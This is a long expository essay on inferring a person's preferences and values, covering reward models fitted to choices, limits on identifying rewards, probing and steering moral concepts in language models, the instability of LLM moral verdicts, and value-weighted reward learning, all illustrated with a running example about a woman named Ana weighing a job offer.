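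The pooled reward doesn't have to match the average of the individual rewards. Suppose two people have a reward difference of +2.2 in favour of deferring, and a third has a difference of −6. The average difference is about −0.5, which favours accepting. But their probabilities of picking the deferral are 90%, 90% and 0.2%, which average 60%, so the pooled model favours deferring by 0.4. The strength of the third person's preference barely counts, because a probability can't fall below zero. More generally, Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward, the pooled fit ranks options by their Borda score, which is how often a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative.

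Real annotators often disagree. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, yet two separate pools of annotators ranked six language models in the same order. Pooled judgements can therefore be good enough for ranking products even when we can learn little from them about any one judge. Some of the disagreements may come from carelessness rather than different tastes, and we can't distinguish the two with a single judgement from each expert.

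If nobody recorded who made which choice, each person's preferences can't be recovered. Ten choices for each of two options could come from Ana and Marko, who prefer opposite options, or from two people with no preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three options.

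Fitting Ana's model to her choices alone removes Marko's influence, but it can still combine choices she made in different circumstances. She may pick the deferral nine times in ten after a visit to her father and the acceptance nine times in ten after a good call with the hospital. If the record doesn't include the visit or the call, the fitted difference between the two options is zero. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context, and proposes estimating a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. That could show the assistant that Ana's answers vary, but not which answer applies today.

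### Opposite rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfect record of one person's behaviour doesn't determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal, and found that it is large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy is equally good. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule narrows the choice, but it is not evidence that the chosen reward is the person's own.

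In the tram example, we got 4.2 for the visit by assuming that the ride was worth −2 to Ana. If she hates trams and the ride is worth −5, a visit worth 7.2 would explain the same behaviour, going on nine evenings out of ten. Observing her in a different situation would help separate the two values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a certain kind of noisy chooser, behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

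If Ana's father moved to a clinic next door, she would no longer need the tram. We would then expect her to miss about 15 visits in a thousand if a visit is worth 4.2, and fewer than one in a thousand if it is worth 7.2. The predictions differ under the two rewards, but it would take years of observing her evenings to tell which reward is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine a person's reward. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observed policy is $\pi=p(R)$. Suppose Ana's reward is +1 for deferring, 0 for declining and −1 for accepting. If she is rational, she defers. If the signs of all her rewards are reversed and her planner always picks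 the option with the lowest reward, she still defers, and she also acts the same in every other situation. More generally, any reward fits her behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

A system can't rule out the absurd explanation that Ana is perverse just by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that measure, reversing both the planner and the reward makes the program only slightly longer, since it adds two minus signs. Other absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, such as a planner that ignores the reward and does whatever Ana does.

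A sensible explanation of Ana's behavior is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number will pay more or less for chocolate depending on that number, and the effect is weaker for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of both effects for Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it, so it remains a conjecture.

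Many scientific theories have two parts that could be reversed together without changing any prediction. In most sciences this is harmless, because the purpose of the theory is to predict. But according to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them. Ana's assistant would take the reward out of the pair and pursue it with its own competent planner, so with the reversed reward it would accept the job.

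Opposite rewards can also explain the same act without a perverse planner. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Calling is sensible under either reward, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which reward she has.

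### How far assumptions about error help

The Bradley–Terry model already excludes the perverse Ana, because it assumes that people tend to pick what is better for them. Nobody could derive that from her choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. They point out that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants. The practical issue is how much a system has to assume.

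*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about a person who is still finding out what is good for them. The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee good estimates of the rewards.

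The stronger assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that their own estimates approach the true rewards. How often they choose each action then reveals the rewards. If Ana settles into deferring 70% of the time, declining 20% and accepting 10%, then with $\beta=1$ deferring beats declining by 1.25, and declining beats accepting by 0.69. The results behind this are theorems rather than findings from experiments with people. Knowing which action is best would be enough to answer the company today, but not to decide whether Ana should pay a fee to keep the offer open.

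Real mistakes are often systematic. Say the company also sent a form, which Ana means to fill in every evening but puts off on nine evenings out of ten. A noisily rational model would estimate the value of filling it in as 2.2 below that of leaving it, as if she didn't want it done. A model that allows for procrastination could assign the higher value to filling it in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This can work if the person's bias is among those the model allows for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how preferences lead to behaviour.

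Ana could also just say that she wants the form sent. The forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses a much larger version of this idea. Ambitious value learning means learning, from a person's behaviour, an explicit function for what they care about, so that a system pursuing it could do better for them than they would do themselves. A system that imitated the person could at best match them. A commenter suggested first finding out how people want their lives to go. The essay's author replied that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. The author thought this assumption was better than most but could be wrong. The commenter answered that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go.

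Research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann supports that doubt, because people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If Byrnes is right, what Ana says about family also partly reflects how saying it makes her look. Her remark about the form is still useful because it makes one wrong reading of her delays much less likely, but the assistant should treat it as further evidence that could be wrong.

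How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the assistant is for. If it only has to write the reply Ana would have written, the ambiguity does little harm, because the rational and perverse explanations predict the same reply. According to Christiano, the difficulty is in finding a policy better than the one the system learns from. To send the form that Ana keeps putting off, the assistant must decide that her delay is a mistake and not a preference. That decision requires an assumption about her errors, and a poor assumption could lead the assistant to override something she wants.

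### What one number leaves out

Suppose the assistant has correctly learned that, for Ana, deferring has a reward 2.2 higher than accepting. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values or ethical principles. The assistant therefore has no record of why Ana prefers to defer, and her reason matters once a new kind of option appears, such as doing the job from home and starting on Monday.

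Either of two reward functions could have produced the 2.2. One gives Ana credit for each week before the job starts, and the other for each evening with her father.

| Reply | Weeks before start | Evenings with father in the next 8 weeks | Reward from weeks | Reward from evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and move now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer for 8 weeks | 8 | 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Work from home, start Monday | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2.2 |

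Both functions fit every choice Ana has made between deferring and accepting. For the choice between working from home and moving now, the first predicts that she is equally likely to pick either, while the second predicts that she picks working from home nine times in ten. A third function might have learned only that she picks longer letters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that people who judge replies may favour longer ones because they appear more helpful.

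Ana could settle the matter by explaining that she can't leave her father now. But the Bradley–Terry fit uses only her choice of draft, so her explanation would not change the model.

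## How do learned systems hold ethical concepts?

Unlike a program that only fits a reward to choices, a language model can read Ana's remark that she can't leave her father now. Experiments can test whether her words activate anything like a concept of care inside the model.

### How predicting text could teach a concept

A language model trained only to predict text could form a concept of care without being told what care is. For example, in a story about a man who let his sick father call for water all night, the next word after "His sister has never" is probably "forgiven". The training text contains many stories in which someone neglects a person who depends on them, and blame, quarrels or apologies tend to follow. An internal quantity that rises in all these stories would improve the model's predictions, and training favours whatever improves them. Millidge proposes that children's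 concepts originate in much the same way.

This argument shows only that a concept of care would be useful to the model. Cruder associations might be nearly as useful, for instance if "father" and "alone" often appear shortly before words of blame.

Some earlier systems learned directly from moral judgments. Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. It responded to a new situation with a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Kaleido, by Sorensen and colleagues (2023), learned from situations paired with values, rights and duties. It could list which of these applied to a new situation and whether each counted for or against the act. Kaleido's output is closer to what Ana's assistant needs, though neither system was built to model one person.

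Later research has mostly put moral questions to general-purpose models instead. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, write that most of these studies use fixed scenarios, and that models tend to match people's preferences in clear cases and to be uncertain or biased in harder ones. Other researchers have started looking for ethical concepts inside the models.

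### Reading a direction

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, 4,096 of them in one of the smaller Llama models. We can call this list the internal state and treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To look for care, a researcher can average the states for texts about care, average the states for other texts, and subtract. The result is a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. The score of a new text is how far its state $h$ lies along that direction:

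$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{care}}-\bar h_{\text{other}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{care}}-\bar h_{\text{other}}\rVert},\qquad \text{score}=v\cdot h$$

Suppose each state had only two numbers. If Ana's messages about care average (4, 3) and her other messages average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. A new message with state (2, 2) scores 2.8, slightly nearer to the average for messages about care.

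A linear probe also scores a text by a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, but its weights are learned from labelled examples. The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself. A linear probe can succeed only if the internal numbers already hold the information in a simple form. If it fails, the information may still be there in a more complicated form.

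A probe can succeed and still have found a different concept from the one intended. Most of Ana's messages about care mention the hospital, so the direction may track talk of hospitals instead. Her assistant's makers could check this with texts that involve only one of the two, such as a hospital invoice and an offer to look after a neighbour's child.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five such directions, one for each concept in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models, trained only to predict text, and a version of each fine-tuned to follow instructions, for 14 in total. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

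To build the directions, they took a published set of one-sentence moral scenarios, used a language model to extend it to about 200 per foundation, and had experts review the additions. About 200 more scenarios that described breaches of social convention only served as a control. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation.

The labelled posts scored differently from the control in all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The median gap was largest for authority (0.39) and smallest for loyalty (0.24). If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random labelled post would outscore a random control text 57% of the time at a gap of 0.24 and 69% of the time at a gap of 0.71, compared with 50% by chance.

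Yu and colleagues call the directions highly separable, which seems too strong. They also report each gap at the layer where it was largest, which makes the separation look stronger. Still, directions built from short invented scenarios carried over to posts by real people, in models not yet fine-tuned to behave well. This is decent evidence that training a model to predict text is enough to produce some moral distinctions.

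The directions already existed before fine-tuning, which only changed them. Fine-tuning widened the gap for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. It also made the Llama directions more consistent. In the smaller Llama model, the labelled posts scored below the control in a third of the layers before fine-tuning and in only 4% afterwards.

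The team also broke some of the directions into finer parts with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features from a very large set, for example 64 out of about 131,000. In one Llama model, the features for care fell into groups for physical suffering and for emotional distress. If Ana's father is comfortable but lonely, a model that responds only to the physical suffering group would miss why she wants to stay.

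Yu and colleagues also take their results to support the view that morality has several foundations, rather than reducing to harm. This is less convincing because they built one direction per foundation from scenarios that people had already sorted by foundation. The same procedure would probably find five directions for cooking, football and three other topics. They checked that the groups of scenarios were similar in length and had no shared negative tone, but a direction for loyalty could still be partly a direction for talk about teams and families.

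### Changing the state

Activation steering applies the use test to a direction by adding it to the internal state while the model is working:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and whether it goes towards or away from the concept. In the two-number example, a push of 5 moves Ana's message from (2, 2) to (5, 6) and raises its care score from 2.8 to 7.8. The model then continues from the altered state.

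Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along each of the five directions, at several strengths, while the models answered a standard moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and direction, answers about the target foundation changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering with the ten sparse features that best matched a direction worked at least as well as steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 cases. It also shifted answers to Schwartz's value questionnaire and to a question about political views. Steering preserved performance on a general knowledge test as long as its strength was no more than a fifth of the state's usual size.

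This shows that a push along the direction is enough to change the answers, but not that the model relies on the direction without the push. A better test of that reliance would remove only the part of the state that lies along the direction and check whether the model's moral judgments get worse. The direction also contains everything else that differed between the two sets of texts, so the push may alter tone or topic as well. A shift in questionnaire answers may not carry over to the letters the model writes for Ana.

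### Which situations count as alike

Researchers can also compare a model's internal states with each other, without choosing a direction in advance. They record the state for each of many texts, measure how close each pair of states is, and check whether people judge the texts with close states to be similar. A good match is evidence that the model's overall arrangement of the texts resembles people's, but it doesn't show which concept is responsible, since people and models might both be grouping the texts by topic.

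Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked whether human-like representations help a system learn what people approve of in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, most of them about what people owe each other. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, and 200 others judged how similar the actions were, with more than 20 judgments for each pair.

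A simple learning program then had up to 250 turns. On each turn it chose among ten of the actions, and its reward was the chosen action's average ethical rating plus some noise. The program estimated the reward of an untried action from the rewards of similar ones. Two of the actions were refusing to pay a taxi after a ride and stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. If the program treats these as similar, a low reward for one lowers its estimate for the other. If it instead groups refusing to pay the taxi with asking a police officer for directions, because both involve getting somewhere, it has to learn separately that refusing to pay earns a low reward.

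The researchers took the similarities from 16 embedding models. Programs that used more human-like similarities tended to earn more reward and choose fewer immoral actions, but the rank correlations were only 0.24 and −0.31. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the rankings. When the researchers gradually scrambled the human judgments instead, the correlation between human-likeness and reward was 0.89. But only the scrambling varied in that experiment, while the embedding models also differed from each other in many other ways. Similarities from GPT-3.5 matched the human ones poorly, at 0.15, but still worked well.

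The unaltered human judgments worked best, which is encouraging for an assistant that will get only a few ratings from Ana and must apply each one to many situations. But both the similarities and the ratings in this study were averages. If Ana feels that phoning her father every night is nearly the same as being there, and the colleague with an ill father doesn't, one arrangement of situations can't be right for both of them.

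### How often verdicts flip

We might expect a model with a usable concept of care to give the same verdict on a situation when only the wording changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote the posts in various ways. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault. They could choose the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

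| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (share of posts on which three identical runs disagreed) | 8.3% |
| One sentence removed, or a trivial detail added or altered | 7.5% |
| A short persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| The story retold from a neutral first-person or third-person view | 24.3% |
| The same instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
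| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, but changing the narrator or how the researchers asked made a large difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the manner of asking matters more than anything else they varied, but their figures don't quite establish this. The bottom three rows come from 100 posts chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable, so the smaller sample contained a larger share of the contested cases. The 55% is also inflated because another model had to turn free-form advice into one of the five verdicts, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time.

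In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," all three blamed him instead.

Four models built to reason at length before giving a verdict still reversed their verdicts 19.4% of the time when the way they were asked changed.

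Sauter and Schirmer took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free some hostages, and changed facts that ought to matter. In one variation, the hostages become "your family". Others spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule or describe the victims' suffering vividly. They put every version to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options to average out their effects. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

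People changed their answers too. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, they became 12 points more likely to break the rule for family or friends, 11 points more likely after a vivid description, and 8 points more likely when the text named the consequences. Naming the consequences had the largest effect on most of the models. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it would change its answers where people did. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but in two of the three variations it tracked their shifts better than the other models singled out for comparison.

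### Playing a character

A developer might describe Ana in the prompt, hoping the model will judge as she would. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 invented characters and answer a 30-question moral questionnaire ten times as each character. They measured changes in ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, not how often judgments flipped.

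When the same character answered the same question again, its ratings typically varied by 0.01 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, and by 0.3 points in the least consistent models. Between characters, ratings varied by 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Even in the least consistent models, the choice of character changed the answers at least twice as much as chance did. The models differed about 33-fold in consistency but only 1.6-fold in how much the character changed their answers. Costa and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning determines a model's consistency, while the original training on text determines how much the character changes its answers. They compared finished models, though, and didn't vary the training themselves.

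The characters were fictional, so nobody could check whether the answers moved towards what such a person would say. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares models with real people. Both judged a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the doctor's character across these options much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.90 in one of two comparisons, though each correlation rests on only four averages.

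The models and the people attributed different motives to the doctor. People thought the doctor no keener to help others after reporting the fraud than after staying silent, whereas every model gave a higher rating for reporting, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected more hostility towards the colleague when the doctor reported the fraud, which the models mostly did not. When Wu and Dreher told the models to answer as respondents of a given age, sex and student status, these details made little difference. An age gap of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by 0.22 points at most. If that holds more widely, giving an assistant Ana's age and sex will do little to make it judge as she does, and a fuller description will change its judgments but may not make them match hers.

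### What an unstable verdict means

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the flips happen because the models have no moral concepts and respond to surface wording. Trivial edits hardly changed the verdicts, and Yu and colleagues found moral directions even in base models. But Yu and colleagues studied different models from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and a gap that shows up 57% of the time would still allow many mistakes about loyalty.

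The concept might instead be present but weakly connected to the verdict. The best evidence is that moving identical instructions to another part of the prompt flipped 22.5% of verdicts, though the story and the task stayed the same. Measuring the score for care or fairness in both versions would help. If the verdict flips but the score doesn't change, the connection is weak, whereas if both change, the model's reading of the story depends on where the instructions are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recorded only verdicts and written explanations, and outsiders cannot access the internal states of two of their four models.

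Some flips are reasonable. A person who would break the law for a daughter but not for a stranger still has a concept of law. The persuasive remarks are harder to classify because in one of them the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, which is evidence about who was at fault. Changing the narrator may also change the information given. Someone who asks whether they were wrong has at least considered the possibility, and a neutral retelling omits this.

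Sauter and Schirmer partly separate a real change of priorities from indecision by counting how many of the original dilemmas a model was nearly undecided on, meaning it broke the rule 40% to 60% of the time. A reversed decision in one of those dilemmas is weak evidence of changed priorities. As expected, models that were undecided more often also reversed more decisions. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided and still reversed many decisions when the text added suffering or consequences, which looks more like a real change of priorities. The study had no control with morally irrelevant additions, so some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the moral content.

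In one small Llama model, the researchers also found a direction for each of the three kinds of context. Adding it made the model react more strongly to the context, while subtracting it could cancel the reaction altogether, with a loss of 1 to 3 points on general tests. At least in that model, a developer can adjust sensitivity to context. The right amount depends on whom the model is acting for, since people differ in how far they would go for their families.

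### Loyalty in general and Ana's loyalty

Even if a model's direction for loyalty separated loyal from disloyal acts every time, it would still be an average over about 200 short scenarios that experts had approved. Ana may draw the boundaries of loyalty differently. Her employer kept her on through a bad year, and she may feel that leaving now would be a betrayal. The colleague might call the same feeling good manners and reserve the word "loyalty" for family.

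The direction also contains no information about how much loyalty matters to Ana. She could agree that leaving is disloyal and do it anyway, with little regret, or she could turn down twice the salary to avoid it. Steering can make loyalty count for more in a model's answers, but someone has to choose the strength, and the direction doesn't indicate which strength would fit Ana. If she wrote to her employer that she owed them another year, the model would compute the letter's loyalty score from the text alone, so an identical letter from the colleague would get the same score.

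## How can one model join ethical concepts to the worth of actions?

A reward fitted to Ana's choices predicts that she will defer but doesn't explain why. Scoring her letter for loyalty with a language model doesn't show how much loyalty matters to her. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose value system learning, which tries to supply both the reason and the weight. It scores each outcome on each value concept, multiplies each score by how much that concept matters to one person, and uses the total as that person's reward.

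### Shared scores and personal weights

The method starts from a list of value concepts that someone has already picked as relevant to the setting. For each concept, a function gives every outcome a number for how far it realises that concept. Together these functions form the grounding function, which the method takes to be roughly the same for everyone in the setting. The value profile is personal. It consists of weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The total for option $e$ and person $j$ is

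$$A_j(e)=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,A_i(e)$$

where $A_i(e)$ is the option's score on concept $i$ and $w_{j,i}$ is the weight that the person gives to this concept. Ranking the options by their totals gives the person's value system.

Suppose Ana's weights are 0.3 for achievement, 0.5 for care and 0.2 for security. Her brother, who thinks she should go, has weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Reply | Achievement | Care | Security | Ana's total | Her brother's total |
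|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Decline | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Defer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Ana's total for accepting is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42. Her best reply is to defer, and her brother's would be to accept. They agree about how each reply would affect achievement, care and security, and differ only in how much weight they give each value.

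Because the model keeps the scores separate from the weights, it can handle changes that a single fitted number can't. If Ana's father recovers, the care score for accepting might rise from 0.1 to 0.7. Her total for accepting would then be 0.72, and she would take the job even though her weights had not changed. If the company offers work from home, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the model gives it 0.69 and ranks it first, although Ana has never faced such a choice.

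Her preference for deferring over declining is fragile, though. With these scores, deferring ranks higher whenever her weight on achievement is above 2/7 (about 0.286), however she divides the rest between care and security. Ana's weight is 0.3, so underestimating it by 0.015 would be enough to result in the wrong letter. Raising the care score for declining from 0.90 to 0.93 would have the same effect.

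We also can't interpret the weights without knowing the scale of the scores. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, although it is slower. But if we measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2. The totals become −9.2 and −9.6, so with the same weights the driver now takes the city route. We therefore learn little about Ana from a weight of 0.5 on care until we know how far apart the grounding function's care scores are.

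Most of what an assistant does takes several steps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a course of events scores the sum of its steps, so each step brings a list of rewards, one per concept. Researchers call this a multi-objective reward. Ana's weights turn the list into one reward, which any ordinary reinforcement learner can use. Since an action value is an expected sum of rewards, it divides in the same way for any fixed policy $\pi$:

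$$Q_j^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The assistant could therefore work out how much care and achievement each contribute to the action value of asking for eight more weeks. This model uses both senses of "value" in one calculation.

### How a system would learn the scores and the weights

Engineers often set such scores by hand. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a drone carrying medical supplies should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50. They cite designers of self-driving cars whose penalties for a collision range from 10 to 1,000. They instead take the scores from equations that specialists already use, such as a predator–prey model for the harm a drone does by scaring wildlife. In their simulated grids, this method was more consistent than setting rewards by hand. But specialists have no equation for how much care an eight-week delay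 shows to an ill father.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding function from comparisons instead. People who know the setting compare two courses of events and judge which one realises a concept more, and by how much. The amount matters because weights will later be used to trade one concept against another. People could give these judgements by rating each course of events. If one gets 5 for care and the other 3, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the ratings into $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, or 0.88. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.73. The formula is the same as for Ana's choice of draft, but 0.88 now measures the size of a difference, not the probability of a choice. A network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers.

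The researchers prefer comparisons at this stage because behaviour reveals too little. If someone always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, their choices show that *a* is best, but not whether *b* is better than *c*. The researchers prove that a perfect fit to the comparisons recovers the true scores up to an added constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the courses of events.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from one person's behaviour. The program starts with trial weights, calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares the results with what the real person did. If Ana's actions in the evening serve care more than the trial weights predict, the program raises the weight on care and tries again.

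### Tests on simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only on simulated agents. They gave each agent a set of weights and made it act on the same kind of weighted sum that the method assumes. The tests can therefore show whether the method recovers weights that exist, but not whether people have such weights.

In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise act on two concepts, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives above all else). Evacuating people through a fierce fire in an unfamiliar building scores well on proximity but may score badly on professionalism. The other simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers choose routes by sustainability (fuel use), comfort (a penalty that rises with speed) and efficiency (travel time).

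The program learned the firefighters' scores from 10,000 comparisons per concept and the drivers' from 7,000. The next table compares some of the true weights with the learned ones. Accuracy is the share of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences or routes that the learned model ranked as the agent would.

| Simulated agent | True weights | Learned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
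| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| Driver | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Driver | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Driver | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The program recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. The last driver gives no weight to sustainability, but the program assigned it 0.148, all taken from efficiency. Yet the learned policy reproduced this driver's routes perfectly. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel in this network, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes.

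As with Ana's tram rides, the behaviour has more than one possible explanation. If every visit to her father also served a family custom, the program could conclude that she visits out of tradition when she actually visits out of care. The mistake would do no harm until care and tradition conflicted, for example if the family wanted her to attend a wedding on the evening of his operation.

The experiments also made learning the weights easier than it would be for Ana's assistant. The program received the exact frequency of every action under each agent's policy, whereas the assistant would have only a record of what Ana did. The drivers' scores were also easy to learn because the network's inputs were the fuel use, comfort cost and travel time that defined them. The reported accuracies don't measure how well a different driver's weights would have predicted the same rankings, which is the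 comparison needed for the person test.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to real data on how travellers choose between train routes. These were single choices, not the sequences of actions that an assistant has to plan.

### Grouping people with similar weights

The same paper introduced the idea of sorting people into groups that share a set of weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to sequences of actions. Its program puts each agent into the group whose weights best predict that agent's comparisons, refits the shared scores and the group weights, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each group. Throughout training, it has the agents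 compare courses of events that its current policies produce.

These live questions greatly improved the policies. In a smaller firefighter simulation with 15 agents, a version of the program without them still predicted 91.5% of the agents' comparisons on average, but policies trained on its rewards scored 0 on a measure of how well a set of policies covers the best available trade-offs. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. With live questions, the program predicted 96.8% of the comparisons and its policies scored 39.0. The rewards learned without live questions ranked old examples well but failed in the new situations that a policy trained on them creates. High accuracy on Ana's past comparisons would therefore be poor evidence that an assistant could safely act for her.

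The other test used a simulated car whose goals were achievement, safety and comfort. The 28 agents weighted these goals in 14 different ways, and the program sorted the agents into four to six groups. It predicted about 91% of their comparisons, but its comfort scores agreed with the agents' own judgments of comfort only 75% of the time, even though the researchers had given all the agents the same idea of comfort.

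Grouping requires fewer separate sets of weights, but Ana then gets her group's weights instead of her own. Suppose the group's weights are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20, each within 0.05 of hers. Declining now totals 0.64 and deferring 0.615, so the assistant turns the job down. A group's weights can fit its members well on average and still produce the wrong choice for one of them when the totals are close.

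### Choices that no weights can explain

A weighted sum fixes one rate of exchange between any two concepts. With Ana's weights, a gain of about 0.17 in achievement makes up for a loss of 0.1 in care. This rate is the same whether her father has company all day or none at all, though people may not make trade-offs this way.

Suppose Ana's aunt insists on care of at least 0.8 and, once an option meets that demand, wants as much achievement as possible. Write each option as (achievement, care). She prefers (0.3, 0.8) to (0.1, 1.0), since both meet her demand and the former offers more achievement. She also prefers (0.4, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.7), because 0.7 is too little care. If her weights were $a$ for achievement and $c$ for care, her choices would require

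$$0.3a+0.8c>0.1a+1.0c \;\Rightarrow\; a>c$$

$$0.4a+0.9c>0.6a+0.7c \;\Rightarrow\; c>a$$

No single set of weights satisfies both choices. A program that fitted weights to an equal number of each would settle on $a=c$, which implies that the aunt is indifferent in both cases, even though she follows a consistent rule.

Weighted sums can also overlook compromises. For example, three options might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two concepts. A person who refuses to sacrifice either concept would choose the third. But if the weights add up to 1, one of them is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme options always gets a total of at least 0.5, while the compromise gets 0.4.

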